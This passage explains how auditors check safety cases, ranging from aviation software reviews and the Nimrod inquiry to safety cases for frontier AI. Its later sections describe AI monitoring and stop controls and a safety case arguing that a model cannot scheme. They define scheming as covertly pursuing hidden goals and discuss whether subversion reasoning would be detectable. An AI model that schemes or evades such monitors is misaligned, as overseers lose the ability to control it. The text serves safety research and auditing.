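Auditors therefore also select links by risk. The robot's fault tree shows which component failures can lead to a collision on their own. Suppose 40 links concern those failures, and the auditor checks all 40 plus another 19 chosen at random. If there is an 80% chance that the fatal link is among the 40, the chance of finding it rises from 3% to about 80%. But this auditor learns less about how carefully the developers keep their records, because if 5% of all links are wrong, 19 random links will include a wrong one only 62% of the time.

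An auditor can't find missing links by sampling the recorded ones. Uber's engineers, for example, had no requirement for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so there was no link to sample. To find such gaps, the auditor takes each hazard from the independent list and looks for the requirement that deals with it.

### The FAA's staged software reviews

Problems in a decomposition are cheaper to fix before engineers build on it. The FAA (2011) described four reviews, spread over the life of a project, to check compliance with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Engineers call these reviews stages of involvement.

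| Review | When it takes place | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The first plans and standards are complete | Whether the plans would satisfy DO-178B if the developers followed them, along with the safety assessment and the software level |
| Development | Typically, at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete and reviewed | The requirements, design and code, and the links between them |
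| Verification | Typically, at least half of the verification and test data are complete and reviewed | Test cases, procedures, results, coverage and problem reports |
| Final certification | The developers have finished the final build and its verification | The exact final version, its remaining problems and a summary of compliance |

Under the order, the team needed someone who knew software engineering, configuration management and quality assurance, and someone familiar with the system's safety assessment and requirements. The team leader contacted the developer at least six weeks before the visit and asked for the plans to arrive at least ten working days before it. On site, the team heard a briefing from the developer, examined the processes and the product, and presented its conclusions before leaving. The written report followed within six weeks.

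Reviewers had to list every item they examined, with its version and date, and record how they reached each conclusion, so that someone could reconstruct it later. They classified each result as either a finding, which was a failure to show compliance with an objective of DO-178B, or an observation, which was a possible improvement to the process that the developer did not have to address before approval.

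This distinction has a drawback for safety. Suppose the robot's developers followed the same standard and an auditor noticed that children can run faster than the assumed 1.5 m/s. The software may still comply with every objective, because it correctly implements the requirements its developers were given. The problem is in the assessment of the whole system, so the auditor has to raise it with the people responsible for that assessment instead of recording it as an optional improvement to the software process.

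The FAA also used a scoresheet to decide how closely to supervise a project. Favourable answers scored higher, and the maximum scores add up to 212 points. Only 42 of those points concerned the system and software under review. The rest concerned the developer's experience, ability and history, and the people who would carry out reviews on the FAA's behalf. An experienced company could therefore score well even with a complex new design. To limit this, the FAA made an exception for projects whose new technology might require new policy, typically giving them a high level of involvement at Levels A and B and a medium level at C and D.

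The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed the detailed text on the four reviews to give staff more flexibility. The 2018 order keeps sampling and retains the scoresheets as examples, but leaves the number and scope of reviews to be decided for each project. Industry still uses the stages. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, describes the final review as a check that the developers have resolved all findings and observations from the earlier ones.

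The timing would also suit learned components. If an auditor examines the robot's labelling rules when the developers have labelled half their pictures, and finds that the rules leave out construction workers, the developers have to correct only that half.

### Testing the argument

A reviewer can follow every link correctly and still accept a bad argument. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. They drew on general catalogues of fallacies and on three real safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about storing radioactive waste. Five of the fallacies are particularly relevant to a decomposition:

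| Fallacy | What goes wrong | A version for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious composition | The author infers that the whole system is safe from its parts, without considering how they interact | Every component passes its tests, so the robot is safe |
| Oversimplification | The evidence comes from a model, and the author does not show that the model matches the real system | The robot always stops in time in a simulator where no leaves fall |
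| Arguing from ignorance | The author treats a lack of contrary evidence as proof | Nobody has reported another hazard, so there are none |
| Unrepresentative sample | The tested cases differ from those in service | The detector found everyone in pictures taken in June |
| Equivocation | A word changes its meaning during the argument | "Pedestrian" includes wheelchair users in the requirement but not in the labels |

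One of the air-traffic cases contained a clear example of fallacious composition. The argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. In the other case, four premises supported the claim that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one concerned validity, and the other three were that someone had specified parts of the training. An auditor could have passed those three by checking only that the parts had been specified.

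Reviewers can also write defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim, as Bloomfield and colleagues do. For the claim that the scanner catches 19 out of 20 people the detector misses, a defeater might be that both sensors have trouble with black coats. The developers then have to refute the doubt, change the robot or accept the risk openly. Recording their answers shows later auditors which doubts have already been considered.

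A counter-case goes further and argues that the system is unsafe. For the robot, it might run as follows.

- Claim: In winter, the robot misses more pedestrians than its budget allows.
  - The detector misses 200 pedestrians in a million in December.
    - Evidence: A review of stored video.
  - The scanner misses one in five of those people.
    - Evidence: Staged tests with volunteers in black coats at dusk.
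  - The robot therefore misses 40 pedestrians in a million, and its budget allows 5.

The developers can challenge either figure, but they can no longer rely on the average performance of each component. A reviewer's failure to build a counter-case is informative only if the attempt was serious. Greenwell and colleagues similarly do not count arguing from ignorance as a fallacy when the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for contrary evidence.

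### How well reviewers perform

Two of the researchers separately read each of the three safety cases. In the nine pages they examined of one air-traffic case, one reviewer marked 15 flaws and the other 18. Only 4 flaws were marked by both, so together they found 29 different flaws.

The method used for the hazard lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there were. The second reviewer found 18 flaws, including 4 (about 27%) of the 15 the first reviewer found. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the flaws, there were about 68, and the two reviewers together missed more than half of them.

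That estimate is fragile. Most of the flaws were repetitions of one bad inference, and the first reviewer stopped marking it after a few instances, which reduced the overlap. But none of the 13 flaws of other types was found by both reviewers, so agreement was even worse without the repetition. The reviewers did agree on the two cases of fallacious composition in the other air-traffic argument.

This comparison involved two people, neither an expert in the systems concerned, and Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure consistency. They planned controlled trials to test whether their checklist makes reviewers more accurate, but the paper includes no trial results. The practical lesson is that at least two people should review an argument separately before comparing notes.

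Evidence on the wider practice is also limited. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) finds very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. The main earlier study relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. A controlled comparison would be expensive because a company would have to assure the same system twice. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for auditing the robustness of AI systems, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. They have not yet tested whether audits that meet those requirements find more problems.

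### The Nimrod safety case and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

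BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. According to Haddon-Cave, it was the best opportunity to find the danger, but it failed because those involved assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was "safe anyway". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking it.

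An auditor could have found that the analysis was unfinished simply by counting the open hazards. An independent list of hazards might also have included fuel near a hot pipe, and the auditor could then have traced that hazard to its evidence.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, raised a more general problem in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. She argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

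Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They accept that the criticism is credible, but they reject another common objection, that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, saying this is not generally true. They also point out that most safety activities lack evidence of effectiveness, so safety cases should be compared with alternatives such as detailed industry-specific rules.

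The Nimrod case supports Leveson's concern about motivation, because the team assumed the aircraft was safe before analysing it. It is weaker evidence against safety cases as a method. The same team could have filled in a compliance checklist just as carelessly, and a reviewer who does not read the documents will miss errors in any format. Hazard analysis can also feed into a safety case, as it does in the York methods. Both sides can therefore agree on giving someone outside the development team the time and authority to argue that the system is unsafe.

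### Independence, competence and access

ISO 26262 grades the independence of the person who checks safety work:

| Grade | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable, and anyone who does it must be someone other than the author |
| I1 | A person other than the author must do it |
| I2 | The person must come from another team and report to a different immediate superior |
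| I3 | The person must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

For the overall assessment of functional safety, the standard requires I3 at ASIL D and I2 at ASIL C. Even I3 allows the reviewer to work for the company being assessed. An in-house reviewer has easier access to engineers and documents, but the company pays the reviewer's salary.

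UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires an independent assessor to examine the safety case. The assessor may work for the company that makes the product. The standard lists many topics that the safety case must address, and the assessor checks both the coverage of these topics and the supporting argument. The standard sets no minimum performance for the vehicle, so much depends on the assessor's judgement.

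Aviation relies heavily on delegation. The FAA may let authorised designees carry out its software reviews, and according to its 2011 order, a designee works directly with or for the software developer. Designees know the product well and allow a small regulator to oversee a large industry, but they may face pressure from the employer whose work they check. In 2020, a US House committee investigating the 737 MAX reported that 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure. Later that year, Congress gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

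An independent auditor who lacks expertise is of little use. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that practitioners named a shortage of experienced people among their main difficulties. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes reviewing safety arguments as manual work that takes a lot of labour and expensive expertise. Learned components make the review harder to staff, because the team also needs someone who understands training data and statistics.

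The auditor's conclusions also depend on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor query the system and see its outputs.
- White-box access adds internal information about the model, such as its weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

An auditor checking a decomposition needs the documents most of all. The robot's weights don't show why its engineers chose a range of 5 m, and querying the detector would not reveal that they assumed a walking speed of 1.5 m/s.

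### Which rules require a check of the decomposition

| Rule or standard | Who examines the evidence | Does the examination cover the decomposition? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, as the FAA applies it | The FAA or its designees | Yes, from the system requirements allocated to software downwards |
| ISO 26262 | Reviewers with the required grade of independence | Yes |
| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | Yes, as part of the safety argument |
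| UN regulation on automated driving | The approval authority, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | Yes, in so far as the authority assesses the argument as well as the tests |
| EU AI Act | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | Not explicitly |

DO-178C treats compliance and traceability as separate objectives, so high-level software requirements must comply with the system requirements as well as trace to them. But the standard starts from the requirements that system engineers have already given to the software, so it doesn't cover decisions made at the system level, such as Boeing's reliance on pilots to correct MCAS.

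ISO 26262 most directly requires the safety requirements at each level to fully implement those at the level above, so the lower-level requirements must be sufficient as well as linked to the higher-level ones.

The UN regulation on driverless vehicles relies on a safety case, whose arguments connect lower-level claims to higher-level ones. An authority cannot assess those arguments properly without examining the decomposition. How thoroughly it does this depends on its staff, and an authority used to pass/fail tests may need to recruit people who can review an argument.

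Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation that describes the system's design, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the data, and the testing, including signed test reports. An auditor could use this material to check a decomposition, but the Act does not require providers to explain why the lower-level requirements are enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that some providers assess their own systems through internal control, while others need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

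Buscemi and colleagues divide the duties in the Act itself into 11 main requirements, and then into checks an assessor can carry out. For technical robustness and safety, they list seven checks, including stress tests, attempts to attack the system and a way to hand control to a person. None tests whether the requirements for the components would together keep the whole system safe. The researchers do not present their list as exhaustive, so a system could pass every check on it and still fall short of the legal duty.

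Providers also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postpones the duties for high-risk AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

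In the United States, Illinois's audit law and California's auditor registry deal with whether audits take place and who carries them out. Neither ensures that anyone checks a decomposition, which depends on the audit criteria. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan, the developer can pass by following a plan that omits an important hazard.

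## Safety cases for general-purpose models and agents

The delivery robot's engineers could start from its purpose, which is carrying meals along the pavements of one town. A general-purpose language model has no fixed purpose. The same model may write software for a bank and answer a patient's question about medicine. Its developer discovers some of its abilities only after training. An agent is a model that can also act through tools such as a payment system or a company's database.

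*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why requirements are harder to divide for general-purpose models and agents. A model may behave in ways that matter for safety but that nobody specified, so engineers cannot trace that behaviour back to a specification. Prompts, retrieved documents and tools change what the model does, so engineers cannot assess its safety apart from the system around it. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control updates to it, or even know about them.

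### Dividing one requirement for a pharmacy's agent

A hypothetical online pharmacy uses a customer service agent that answers questions, looks up prescriptions and sends replacements for missing parcels. Much of the danger comes from the tools. Without the dispatch tool, a mistake harms customers only if they act on it, but with the tool the agent can post them the wrong tablets. The hazard also depends on the customer. "Take your usual dose tonight" is harmless advice for most people, but dangerous for someone who has forgotten they already took it.

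The robot's engineers defined its operational design domain by inputs such as daylight and ice. The pharmacy's engineers cannot do this because the pharmacy does not control what people write, but they can limit what the agent does. For example, it may send medicines only to existing customers, and must pass any message about symptoms to a pharmacist.

The engineers require that no more than one conversation in a million (again an illustrative figure) result in the agent sending the customer a medicine they should not be taking. They divide this requirement among four parts.

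| Part | Allocated requirement | Wrong orders left per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with its prompt and memory | Propose a wrong order in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool permissions | Reject any medicine that is not on the customer's prescription record (expected to stop 9 in 10 wrong orders) | 100 |
| Filter, a second model that compares each order with the conversation | Stop 9 in 10 of the wrong orders that remain | 10 |
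| Human approval | A pharmacist rejects 9 in 10 of the wrong orders that remain | 1 |

An auditor can read the code behind the tool permissions and confirm that it rejects orders for any medicine missing from the record. But the figure of 9 in 10 depends on which mistakes the model makes. For example, the code will let an order through if a doctor stopped the medicine yesterday and the record still lists it.

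Language models often make the same mistakes, so the filter may share the first model's. If it stops only half of the wrong orders that reach it, the agent sends 5 wrong orders per million conversations instead of 1.

Human approval is limited by the reviewer's time and attention. If the agent has 10,000 conversations a day and each ends in an order, one pharmacist working eight hours would have less than three seconds for each order and would see a wrong one about once every ten days. The pharmacy could require approval for only the riskiest 2% of orders, which would allow more than two minutes for each. But if wrong orders are spread evenly across risk levels, 98% of them would skip approval, and the agent would send nearly 10 wrong orders per million conversations.

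The first row of the table covers more than the model's weights. If a manager adds "resolve every complaint in one conversation" to the prompt, the agent may send replacements more readily, even though nobody has changed the model or the code. Test results from before the edit are for a different component, so the pharmacy has to record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and filter, along with the memory settings, for every test.

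### What published frontier cases argue

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases as a way for the developers of these models to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The paper's definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on frontier models, so it would exclude the pharmacy.

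*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the system is unable to cause one, the second is that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, and the third is that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth, which developers might use for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

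An inability argument depends on tests of what the model can do. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, wrote in 2024 that capability evaluations were enough for the models of that time, because they lacked the abilities needed for risks such as irreversible loss of human control. Lee and colleagues describe a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The template divides that claim into narrower claims about capability and supports them with evaluations. It does not allocate requirements, because no component is meant to prevent harm. If the next model has the ability, the developer needs a different argument.

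A safeguards argument accepts that the model may be capable of harm and relies on the measures around it. These measures come closest to allocated requirements, because each has a specific function and some have numerical limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, describes a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI assigned this control to the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects do not have to build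 their own.

If each step takes its full allowance, about 61 minutes pass between the first sign of concern and the stop. As with the delivery robot's stopping calculation, OpenAI's safety case would have to establish what an agent could do during that period and any delay before the monitoring flags the concern.

In an alignment argument, a developer claims that the model would not cause harm even though it could. This claim resembles a requirement allocated to the model alone, such as the pharmacy's limit of one wrong order in 1,000 conversations. The pharmacy can test its limit because it can define a wrong order, but a developer who claims that a model will never work against its users has to cover situations that nobody has listed.

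Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024 but said they were not full safety cases, which could run to hundreds of pages. It said a full case should ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A developer with such a limit could divide the tolerable risk among its safeguards, as the pharmacy did.

### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that deals with scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as an AI system hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. DeepMind's argument has two premises:

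1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supports the first premise with published literature and its own threat modelling, and the second with evaluations.

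*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers found no model of the system, so they could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A similar gap in the safety case for the pharmacy's agent would leave it unclear whether the case covered the dispatch tool.

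DeepMind also published no hazard analysis or derivation of safety requirements with the case. The reviewers acknowledge that these documents may exist. Without them, an auditor can trace the evaluations to claims about the model's abilities, but not to requirements that a particular component must meet.

Barrett and colleagues also challenge the first premise, which relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They give two counterexamples:

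- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Neither incident required stealth. But the reviewers define severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, so Knight Capital's loss does not qualify. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's case concerns deliberate harm. They show that oversight can miss a dangerous change, but not how much stealth a model would need to cause severe harm on purpose.

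The evaluations gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack these abilities in real use.

The reviewers also praised the case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, and commended DeepMind for releasing them. They found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. The main text of the review does not report a reply from DeepMind to the findings.

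Two things limit the criticism. The reviewers judged the case by the stricter standard for deployment, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Robin Bloomfield also helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the framework they used, so outsiders may give less weight to their finding that the case breaks its rules. The missing system model is more serious, because an auditor using any method would need to know what the case covers.

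### Evidence quality in 112 studies

Lee and colleagues find similar gaps in the research literature. They searched four digital libraries, followed references in the papers they found, and selected 112 studies available by August 2025. Many of the safety cases in these studies rely on tests and audits without stating the quality of that evidence. The table lists the properties that Lee and colleagues say are often missing and applies them to a test in which the pharmacy's model handles 3,000 conversations without proposing a wrong order.

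| Property | What the pharmacy should state |
|---|---|
| Independence | Whether the people who wrote the prompt also wrote the test conversations |
| Coverage | Which medicines, languages and kinds of customer the conversations include |
| Recency | Which versions of the model and prompt the test used |
| Reproducibility | Whether a second run gives the same result |
| Linkage | Which requirement the test is meant to verify |

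Lee and colleagues also find that many studies claim a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline is safe. At most 10% of the studies link safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

The review does not report how many of the 112 studies have each problem with evidence, and a few are general works on safety arguments that do not concern AI. It covers only published work, so it cannot show how well companies trace evidence in their confidential safety cases.

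### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

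The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would check it:

- A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
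- Auditors get enough access to verify the argument.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Under the August arrangements, responsibility for pausing the activity was allocated to staff. The proposal also allocates it to software, which pauses the activity automatically if staff fail to respond, so the safety case no longer depends on someone answering every alert.

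The dissent report resembles the counter-cases that auditors write, but its author works for OpenAI, as do the leaders with a veto. An external auditor would also need a safety case that does more than list good practices. It would have to state a requirement for the whole training run, such as that no model in training acts on the live internet, and explain why containment, monitoring and the stop control are together enough to meet it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

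OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. OpenAI said it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. A model can therefore have a stricter alignment requirement after training than during it, and evidence that was enough for training may not be enough for deployment.

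OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months to test four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. This claim could be written as a requirement on the monitoring system.

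Critics say the assessors' access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. These limits matter for auditing a decomposition because the person who wrote a requirement may be the only one who knows the reason for it.

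### Whether to start from hazards or capabilities

Many safety engineers want developers to analyse hazards and derive requirements before choosing tests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case cannot provide high assurance without a systematic search for hazards. The paper applies STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands, to the whole system around the model, because interactions in that system can cause harm even when nobody can explain what happens inside the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan also call for rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases.

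The other approach starts from what the model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The argument for this approach is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but developers can test whether it has the abilities needed to cause the worst harms.

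The pharmacy's agent shows what each approach finds. An analyst using STPA would ask how the command to send a medicine could be unsafe:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example | Covered by the original division? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A customer runs out of insulin at the weekend | No |
| The agent gives it in the wrong situation | The doctor has stopped the medicine | Yes |
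| The agent gives it too early | The first parcel is only late, so the customer receives a double supply | No |
| The agent stops too soon | It sends one of two medicines that the customer must take together | No |

In the case of the late parcel, all four parts can meet their requirements. The model proposes the right medicine, the medicine is on the record, the order matches the conversation and the pharmacist sees nothing wrong with it. The engineers could make the dispatch tool wait until the courier confirms that the parcel is lost, but a customer who needs insulin would then wait longer. The engineers therefore also need a requirement to pass urgent cases to a pharmacist.

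Capability thresholds would not reveal any of this, because a model can be far below "High" in all three categories and still send a double supply. But a pharmacy's analysts probably wouldn't consider whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and they couldn't test for that competently if they did. The model's developer can run those tests, and its findings apply to every company that uses the model.

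Nobody can list all the model's functions, but this agent's are much easier to list because it can only write messages, look up records and send medicines. The pharmacy should therefore start with hazards. An agent that can run any program on a computer is harder to analyse because its possible actions are almost unlimited. Its engineers can still start from the losses they want to prevent, such as deleted records, and work back to the permissions that make those losses possible.

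Evaluations can also miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. This is evidence against relying on evaluations alone, but it does not show that a hazard analysis would have predicted the failures.

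Thresholds also need a reliable measure of capability. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek news report from December, says OpenAI's leaders propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not indicate which harm a safeguard must prevent, so developers would still have to derive that requirement from a hazard.

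The pharmacy needs results from both approaches. It can treat the model as a safety element out of context, like the robot's bought-in detector, and ask the supplier for its capability evaluations and its assumptions. If the supplier assumes that a person approves any action that could injure someone, the pharmacy's design may violate that assumption, because 98% of orders might go out without a pharmacist seeing them.
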